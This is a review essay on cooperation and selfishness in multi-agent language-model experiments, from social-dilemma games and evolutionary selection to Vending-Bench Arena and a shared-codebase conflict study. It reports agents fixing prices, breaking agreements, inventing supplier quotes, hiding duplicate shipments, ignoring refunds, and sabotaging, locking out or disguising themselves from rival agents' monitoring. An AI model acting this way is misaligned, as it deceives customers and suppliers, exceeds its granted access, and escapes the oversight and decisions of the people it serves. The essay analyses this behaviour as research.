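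*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared altruistic, selfish and mixed societies of language models that shared a renewable resource. The agents could punish one another, learn from successful agents and vote on a common rule. When the resource grew quickly, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in how long a society lasted, and the initial mix of altruistic and selfish agents explained 2%. When it grew slowly, the mix had no consistent effect across models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents tended to stick to their initial norms.

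Survival is an ambiguous measure of how selfish these agents became. A society also counted as collapsed when its first member starved, and altruistic agents sometimes starved because they harvested too little. The starting instructions also differed in how much they emphasised the future as well as in concern for others, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. For example, one altruistic agent's norm was to preserve the lake for future generations, while a selfish agent might start with the aim of maximising its catch while fish were abundant.

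Huynh and colleagues recorded every agent's contributions and earnings, which makes their results easier to interpret. Qwen's missing payment usually made the group fail, but Qwen still kept slightly more than the members who had paid in full. That advantage would matter if users compared the agents' earnings and copied the agent that earned the most.

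## Large populations in which users copy the agents that earn most

If users switched to Qwen because it earned more, free-riding would spread through the population even though no agent had changed its behaviour. Whether this selection favours short-sighted agents depends on which agents are already common and how long they interact.

### Tit-for-tat against constant defection

Suppose everyone in a large population uses either an agent that plays tit-for-tat or one that always defects. The agents meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1. After each round, the pair plays again with probability δ, which reduces the weight of later payoffs just as impatience would. The table gives an agent's expected total from one partner.

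| Agent and its partner | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat with tit-for-tat | 30 | 7.5 |
| Constant defection with tit-for-tat | 14 | 6.5 |
| Tit-for-tat with constant defection | 9 | 1.5 |
| Constant defection with constant defection | 10 | 2.5 |

When δ is 0.9, tit-for-tat earns 16 more than constant defection if the partner plays tit-for-tat, and 1 less if the partner always defects. It therefore earns more on average once it makes up over 1/17 of the population, or about 6%. When δ is 0.6, the gain and the loss are both 1, so tit-for-tat needs more than half. In general it needs a share above

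(1 − δ) / (3δ − 1),

which rises to 1 when δ falls to one half. Below that, tit-for-tat can't spread from any starting point.

If users copy whichever agent earns more, tit-for-tat takes over when its initial share is above the threshold and disappears when its share is below it. A population that starts with 30% tit-for-tat will become fully cooperative if δ is 0.9 but will end in constant defection if δ is 0.6. Because tit-for-tat's earnings depend on whom it meets, it can also spread from a very small share if its users mostly deal with one another.

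*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments with these payoffs. Six began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models, and the types with higher scores gained copies over five phases. In one of these, each round had a 75% chance of being the last (δ = 0.25). Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2% of the time and grew from 2 of the 24 agents to 16. GPT-4o-mini cooperated 96% of the time and died out, as did tit-for-tat. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection.

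When the chance of the game ending was 10%, Gemini cooperated 85% of the time and kept its two copies, while GPT-4o-mini gained one copy. The prompts stated this chance, so Gemini was adjusting to it before selection had any effect. GPT-4o-mini didn't adjust, and selection removed it. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and their copying rule exaggerated differences in score.

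### Hundreds of agents with written strategies

Asking a language model for every move becomes expensive in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided this by having models write complete strategies in advance, first in words and then as computer programs. The study first appeared in February 2026, and the May revision used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

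Half of the prompts asked for a collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a selfish one, using words such as "self-interested" or "opportunistic". Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games, for a total of 9,216 across all models. Every game lasted 20 rounds, and players saw how many others had cooperated in each round but not which ones.

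The first was a public goods game in which contributions double, as in Li and Shirado's. The second was a collective risk game in which everyone received 2 if at least half of the players cooperated, and anyone who didn't cooperate kept an extra 1. The third was a shared resource from which defectors took twice as much as cooperators. It regrew fully if everyone cooperated, but a single round in which everyone defected destroyed it for good.

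The programs are easy to read. A typical collective strategy from GPT-5.4 Mini cooperates first and keeps cooperating as long as at least half of the group cooperated in the previous round. A typical selfish strategy from the same model defects in the first and last rounds. In between, it cooperates only after a run of rounds in which most of the others cooperated, and it stops cooperating permanently after two poor rounds in a row.

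Willis and colleagues tested every program against all 5,461 possible histories of a four-player, seven-round game. Collective strategies cooperated more than selfish ones, except in the shared-resource game, where Claude's selfish strategies cooperated more in later rounds, probably because they had taken more at first and then had to let the stock recover.

Selfish strategies from all three models almost always defected in the final round. Some of them cooperated earlier, so they were written to take account of both the value of future cooperation and the point at which that value ended. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) also found a drift towards defection near the end of ten-round games, using older models that chose each move as they played. Among the collective strategies, only Gemini's often defected in the last round, in the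 public goods and shared-resource games. In the shared-resource game, this is best for the group because nobody will need the remaining stock.

### What happened when users copied one another

To simulate selection, Willis and colleagues gave each of 512 users a model and an instruction. The users' agents played in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then looked at another user's earnings and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if the other user had earned more. The table shows the share of users who ended up with collective instructions. The figures in brackets show how well the groups did, from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

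| Game and group size | Weak selection | Standard selection | Strong selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 53% (71%) | 40% (63%) | 18% (49%) |
| Collective risk, 4 | 26% (67%) | 19% (57%) | 24% (56%) |
| Shared resource, 4 | 61% (83%) | 54% (90%) | 12% (94%) |
| Public goods, 64 | 23% (19%) | 10% (4%) | 4% (1%) |
| Collective risk, 64 | 24% (26%) | 9% (23%) | 3% (24%) |
| Shared resource, 64 | 36% (24%) | 20% (14%) | 6% (8%) |

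The standard figures come from runs in which each agent played 16 games between rounds of copying instead of 4, which made little difference.

Selfish instructions won easily in large groups, and the groups did badly. One reason is that a contributor to the public good gets back half of its contribution in a group of 4 but only 1/32 in a group of 64. Another is that small groups sometimes consist entirely of agents with collective instructions, which earn a lot, so other users copy them. If half of the users chose collective instructions, this would happen by chance in about one in 16 groups of 4, and practically never in a group of 64.

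In the shared-resource game with groups of four, strong selection left only 12% of users with collective instructions, yet the groups achieved 94% of the possible range. By then, 87% of users had Gemini with a selfish instruction, and Gemini's selfish strategies preserve the resource well in small groups. The selfish agents that spread through selection are therefore not always short-sighted.

Higher stakes can have the same effect as stronger selection. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) modelled a finite population whose members copy each other with some randomness, and constant defection became more common as all the payoffs grew. The language models tested in the study were not under selection, and they became more cooperative as payoffs grew. A developer who tested only how a model responds to higher stakes would miss how those stakes affect which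 models users choose.

### Model families, old and new

Of the three models, Gemini had the most cooperative selfish strategies and the least cooperative collective ones, so its two kinds of strategy differed least. In large groups, selfish GPT-5.4 Mini strategies spread furthest in the public goods and collective risk games, reaching 66% and 79% of users under standard selection. Selfish Claude strategies led narrowly in the shared-resource game, with 36% of users to GPT's 31%.

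The February version included older models, asked for "exploitative" instead of selfish strategies, and had a different winner. Exploitative strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 won at least 98 of 100 runs in every game with groups of 64. Those from DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B never won. Willis and colleagues warned that the more capable models also write the most effective exploitative strategies. But model generation alone can't explain the difference between the two versions' results, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was in both and did much worse in the second, in which the rival models, the instructions and the copying rule had all changed.

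The wording of an instruction also affects the strategies that models write. In the shared-resource game, all three models responded to the word "collective" with strategies that were closer to the selfish ones than to those prompted by the other three cooperative words.

Cooperation did better in an earlier study with two-player games. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. With the simplest prompt, populations of 12 that began with equal numbers of each type became entirely aggressive in 14% of runs with GPT-4o and 4% with Claude. If earnings had made no difference, this would have happened in about a third of runs. When two-thirds of the population began as aggressive, the figures were 66% and 36%. Aggressive GPT-4o strategies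 were thus at a disadvantage only when they were a minority, much as in the tit-for-tat example.

Random errors in the players' moves generally helped the aggressive strategies, perhaps because partners couldn't tell an accident from an attempt to exploit them. The results don't show that newer models are more selfish. An agent with one partner can punish that partner by defecting, but in an anonymous group of 64 it can only punish everyone at once.

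### Cooperation across generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), successful agents also passed on advice. Twelve copies of one model played 12 rounds of a donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and its partner receives twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so a donor could benefit only if other agents rewarded its generosity. Donors saw what the recipient had last given, and a little about what earlier partners had given. The six richest agents survived into the next generation, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. The experiment ran for ten generations.

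Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They didn't rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they fell with GPT-4o in all five runs. But GPT-4o almost always contributed when playing with copies of itself in Li and Shirado's public goods game, so a model's cooperation in one game may not carry over to another.

Claude's success seemed to depend on how much its agents gave away in the first generation. In the three runs that succeeded, they gave 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average. In the two that failed, they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there may be a threshold of initial giving below which cooperation can't develop, although five runs are too few to locate it.

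Selection may not have caused all of these changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models may have tended to rewrite strategies in those directions anyway. The agents also knew that only the best-performing half would survive, which could have affected their choices.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) removed both complications. Twenty agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did arithmetic for payment, and the researchers replaced any that went bankrupt with agents whose instructions were reworded copies of a successful agent's. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned how the market paid them. In a market with fines for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In one with no fines but a charge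 for every piece of text an agent produced, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that skipped the working survived longer. Rewording alone doesn't explain the fall, because when the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, though this change was not statistically significant.

### What users would reward

In the market that charged for text, selection favoured agents that saved money immediately but gave useless answers. Real users might also choose such agents if they see an agent's costs at once but discover its mistakes much later, or never.

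How long users wait before comparing agents affects which agents they copy, even when they measure earnings correctly. Suppose that the users in the tit-for-tat example judge each agent after a fixed number of rounds with each partner. After two rounds, tit-for-tat earns no more than constant defection, however common tit-for-tat is. After three rounds it earns more if it makes up over a third of the population, and after ten rounds if it makes up over 1/17. Users who compare agents too early can therefore fill a population with defectors, even if the agents would have kept interacting for years.

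Users may have to wait much longer to see defection earn less than cooperation when agents share a resource. In Willis and colleagues' shared-resource game, four agents that always cooperate earn 2 each per round. If one always defects, it earns 4 in the first round, but the stock shrinks, and by round 13 it earns less than 2 per round. After 20 rounds it has still earned about 46 in total, compared with 40 under full cooperation, and its total falls behind only after about 50 rounds. Even then it has earned twice as much as the other members of its group, so users who compare agents only within a group would still copy it.

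An agent that earns a lot at first can also fall behind as the population changes. *CoopEval* (2026) simulated selection among language models in games with added mechanisms that support cooperation, such as contracts. In one public goods example, Qwen-30B earned the second-highest payoff when all the models were equally common but was second from last after selection, possibly because it relied on partners that became rare. With these mechanisms, selection raised the frequency of cooperative outcomes to 90–100%, so copying the highest earners can favour cooperation under suitable rules.

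Reputation could bring the rewards of restraint sooner, if users or other agents avoid those known to exploit their partners. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies public gossip as a way to get self-interested agents to give to partners who can't reciprocate. Cooperation among Claude agents grew less when Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only the recipient's last gift, and nothing about earlier partners. Those who judge reputations also have to be strict enough. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that current language models tend to be too forgiving and can't reliably prevent exploitation in the long run.

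## Open-ended simulations: rival vending businesses and a shared codebase

An agent that runs a real shop can do much more than cooperate or defect. It can email its competitors, mislead a supplier or refuse a refund, and it has no table of payoffs. Most of the experiments described so far leave these choices out, so they may predict little about how agents behave once companies deploy them.

Some of the earlier results support this objection. GPT-4o was generous in the public goods game but not in the donor game, and one model cooperated far less when two options in its prompt swapped places. If such details affect behaviour that much, a test with a fixed list of moves is weak evidence of how an agent that writes its own emails will act.

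In a small game, the agent is also told what the problem is. A seller in an open market has to notice that an agreement is possible, propose it, check that the others are keeping it and remember all this over thousands of messages. Richer simulations can test those steps, but nobody can calculate the best reply in them exactly, so it is harder to tell a sensible response from a short-sighted one. Small games remain useful for making that distinction, because an agreement on prices creates much the same temptations wherever sellers make it.

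### Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench 2, made by the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, is an open-ended simulation in which a model gets $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, sets prices and answers complaints, and its score is the money in its account at the end. Some suppliers try to exploit it, and reliable ones can go out of business. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with one another. In an early 2026 round, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3.

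The July 2026 round had six games between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Inc. Russia reports that the agents knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine. The agents could also complain to the site's management, which never intervened. Every complaint got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

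Andon Labs tells the agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance after one year. A dollar counts the same whether it arrives on day 10 or day 300, so the goal has a δ of 1 until the last day, after which nothing counts. A seller that follows this goal should value a profitable agreement for most of the year, but less so as the end approaches, though sellers that reason backward from the last day may abandon it sooner.

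### The $2.15 price floor

Sol proposed the first price agreement of the round. Each bottle cost the sellers $1.50, and Sol suggested that nobody charge less than $2.15, so that all three would profit. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched that price the next day. Sol then asked management to fine or disqualify Opus, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

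Sol's gain from this depends on how prices changed afterwards. Suppose the three machines sell 100 bottles a day between them, the cheapest seller gets every customer, and sellers tied for the lowest price share the customers equally. At $2.15, each earns $21.67 a day. If Sol charges $2.14 for one day while the others stay at $2.15, it earns $64, a gain of $42.33. The table shows how quickly lower prices would cancel that gain.

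| Price all three charge from the next day | Sol's daily profit | Daily loss compared with the floor | Days until the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.14 | $21.33 | $0.33 | 127 |
| $2.00 | $16.67 | $5.00 | 9 |
| $1.50 | $0 | $21.67 | 2 |

If the others only match the new price, the patience threshold (the minimum δ) for keeping the agreement is above 0.99, so almost any seller would break it. If the cut starts a price war that drives prices to cost, the threshold is about two-thirds. Sol's goal counted future profit as much as present profit (δ = 1), so the cut made sense only if Sol either expected a mild response and had less than about four months left, or expected the price floor to collapse soon anyway.

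Sol may have considered only the first day's sales. It may also have assumed that Opus would keep charging $2.15 after losing all its customers, which would be strategic myopia, or it may have deliberately accepted slightly lower prices later in exchange for one good day. Fehr and Tyran asked their students for a forecast before each choice, and similarly asking Sol to forecast Opus's next price would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

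Opus matched Sol's price of $2.14. If it had cared only about the next day, it should have charged $2.13 and taken all the customers. Matching the price removed Sol's advantage without pushing prices down further, and a patient seller might well do the same. So Opus followed a rival that had broken an agreement, but its lower price isn't evidence that it had become more short-sighted. We can't tell from one exchange whether Opus reasoned this way or simply copied the price it saw.

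### Broken agreements and final balances

Opus was less restrained over the whole round. The balances in this table come from the Japanese site TechFeed, which took them from another outlet's article.

| | Agreements broken in six games | Final balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | about $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | about $3,200 |

The leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page shows that Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five runs of the single-business test. Sol averaged $9,619 on the same test, so Opus did better than Sol when each ran a business alone, but slightly worse when they competed. Several press reports overstate Opus 5's result in the competition. TechRepublic, for example, describes the $11,182 as its average balance after a year of competition.

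At least some of Opus's broken promises were planned. Inc. Russia reports that Opus negotiated minimum prices while intending to undercut them on the most profitable products. Opus also became a wholesaler, offering its rivals discounts if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them and threatening a price war if they refused. Such a threat only makes sense if the seller expects its actions to influence what its rivals do later, so Opus took their reactions into account at least some of the time.

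An agent that plans a breach in advance may still misjudge its consequences. A rival that has lost a day's sales to a broken promise may refuse the next agreement or start breaking its own. Breaking agreements would be easier to justify as part of a long plan in the last weeks of the year than in the first months, but the total of 11 doesn't separate early breaches from late ones. Opus also proposed or joined cartels in all six games, so it may have had more agreements to break.

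The final balances don't show that breaking more agreements earned a model more money. Sol broke far fewer than Opus and earned a little more, while Kimi broke the fewest and earned the least. Kimi may have been worse at running the business for other reasons, and three models are too few to establish a pattern in either direction. Opus also paid much less in refunds, $8.54 over the six games against Sol's $655, but still finished behind Sol. If Sol's total also covers all six games, it came to about $109 a game, or 1.5% of Sol's final balance.

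In one game, Opus reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and effort because there was no clear penalty. It also recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. Both decisions could be far-sighted inside the simulation, where nobody sued and management did nothing. A real company that behaved this way could face fines or lose customers, so an agent that has learned to disregard these risks might appear short-sighted once someone enforced the rules.

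The goal may also encourage price wars. TechRepublic describes each model's mission as making more money than the others, which differs from making as much as possible. If a seller wants only to finish first, a price war that costs every seller $1,000 leaves its rank unchanged. Such a seller, however patient, has no reason to make an agreement that helps all three equally.

### Other Arena rounds

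In April 2026, GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Opus 4.7 invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers and paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested. GPT-5.5 paid all of its refunds and quoted real prices to suppliers. But it also joined price cartels, so its success is evidence that a seller can win without lying to suppliers or refusing refunds, and weaker evidence about whether a seller can win without fixing prices.

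The same model behaved differently against other rivals. In the five games that *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) covers, GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices. Only Claude Fable 5 started price-fixing schemes, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted them. A model's behaviour in one round therefore does not reliably predict its behaviour in the next.

Better conduct has sometimes gone with lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as a step forward in alignment but a step back in performance. The model still joined cartels, though less than its predecessors did, and Andon Labs found none of the deceptive behaviour those earlier models had shown. It is unclear whether Opus 4.8 earned less because it was honest or because it was worse at running the business.

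In a September round, reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models fixed prices, and Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected the idea about thirty times. Over four games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. The average across the three models was about $8,900, compared with $5,900 for the colluding models of July. The new models weren't honest, however. Opus 5.5 lowered the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were its old distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a standing policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

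Opus 5.5 kept 88% of its single-business earnings when it competed, while Opus 5 kept only about 63%. Refusing to collude evidently didn't ruin Opus 5.5's business, but the two models faced different rivals, which could explain the whole difference between their results.

To isolate the effect of broken agreements, researchers would need to run the same models repeatedly and prevent one of them from breaking its promises in half of the games. Every seller in the Arena has the same year-long goal, so researchers would also have to vary the sellers' horizons, as Keppo and colleagues did, to test whether patient sellers start to act like short-sighted ones. Cost is one obstacle to larger experiments. Simulating one business for a year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5.

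Andon Labs' researchers treat the results as observations, not as a firm basis for ranking models, and acknowledge that the agents knew they were in a simulation. Co-founder Lukas Petersson argues that this awareness is no reason to dismiss the behaviour, because nobody has shown that current models separate games from reality as reliably as people do.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

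Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agents couldn't all succeed, whereas rival vending businesses can all make money at once. In each run, three copies of one Claude model had to convert a shared Python program, each into a different language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model, so the results are much less vulnerable to chance than those of a six-game Arena round.

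All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others'. They locked one another out, stopped one another's programs and disguised their own. Some conflicts ended when one agent removed the others' access, and others when all but one agent gave up. In the remaining runs, the agents either agreed to a truce or never settled the conflict.

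Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Conflicts between copies of Opus 4.8 or the Mythos models were mostly over within two hours.

Truces became possible when agents realised that the others were following different instructions and weren't simply hostile. In many of these runs, the agents removed their sabotage, left apologies in the shared files and asked a person to decide. Some copies of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 won by force first, then restored the others' access.

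### Foresight in the codebase conflict

Anthropic suspects that some models coordinate better partly because they can foresee how others will react. On this account, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they did not consider the other agents' goals, which would be a form of strategic myopia. Anthropic also uses "myopically" for agents that follow an instruction literally at the expense of what the user really wants. This second kind of myopia doesn't require a short horizon, because an agent can plan many steps ahead toward a goal it has understood too narrowly.

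The sabotage suggests that the older models had some foresight. In one run, an Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone. To do this, the agent had to predict what the rival would check and how the rival would respond. It apparently did not consider that the rival's task was as legitimate as its own, and that neither of them was likely to stop.

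Looking further ahead can also make force more attractive. A Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' access. It recognised that this could harm real colleagues, but weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable. A short-sighted agent would have less reason to take such a drastic step, because it would consider only the next few minutes of disruption. Foresight gave the agent a reason to end the conflict, but it still had to choose between a lockout and an agreement.

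Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest, agreeing to keep whichever version performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, proposed performance measures that looked neutral but would probably favour it. The others accepted, lost and handed over the program. A self-interested agent could have good reason to accept a biased contest, because even a 10% chance of winning is better than an endless conflict in which it never finishes its task. Self-interest doesn't explain as easily why the losers kept to the result, since they could have resumed the sabotage. Unlike Sol and Opus in the July Arena, these agents kept their agreement when breaking it might have served their instructions.

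Their users may have been displeased, since two of the three had asked for a conversion that the agents abandoned without consulting them. Agents that call a truce and then ask for human help avoid this problem, because they stop the damage and leave the decision to the people who gave the conflicting orders.

The study measures how agents respond to a conflict more than how often conflicts will arise. Anthropic based it on behaviour seen in real use, but deliberately gave the agents incompatible tasks and enough access to lock one another out, two conditions that users will seldom create together. Each group also contained only copies of one model, so we can't tell whether Mythos 5 would still seek a truce with agents that kept escalating, or would escalate too. A LessWrong post with the same title, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, raises the possibility that Anthropic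 trained its newer models to cooperate. If so, better foresight may not explain why they behaved differently.

### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic also ran simpler experiments, in which copies of a model often made the same decision at the same time. In a pricing game, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they began colluding almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed private messaging, the agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

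Agents that reason alike can also stop cooperating all at once. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings. An agent that expects to be the only one to defect would overestimate the gain, because its copies are probably making the same calculation. Anthropic expects deployed agents, which will have different histories and developers, to vary more than this but still less than people do.

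The most extreme result came from a shared computer system in which agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that retried 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000. Anthropic suggests giving agents a shared forum to agree on rules, although whether they follow them would depend on their instructions and on the model.

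These agents were not necessarily short-sighted. If the others are flooding the queue, an agent that waits may never get a job through, and its restraint barely shortens the queue for anyone. Even a very patient agent could then do best by sending requests as fast as the rest, unless it could persuade them all to slow down together.
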